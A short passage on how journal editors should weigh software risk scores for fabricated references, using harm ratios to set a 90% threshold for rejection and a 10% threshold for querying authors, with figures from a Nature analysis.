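If wrongly rejecting a paper does nine times as much harm as missing a fabricated reference, an editor should be at least 90% sure that a paper contains one before rejecting it. The software's score alone doesn't justify that confidence, even for the 100 publications it rated riskiest in Nature's analysis. At most 78 of them contained a fabricated reference, counting all 13 unclear cases, so rejecting all 100 would have been wrong at least 22 times.

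A polite question does little harm to an honest author. If a needless query does only a ninth of the harm of a missed fabrication, the editor should send one whenever the probability that a reference is fabricated is above 10%. An author who cited an obscure thesis can reply with a copy or a library record, which may settle the matter in a day when a database search could not. The editor can then reject a paper only when a person has searched for the reference and the author can't produce it, and ban an author only when their other papers or conduct give further grounds.
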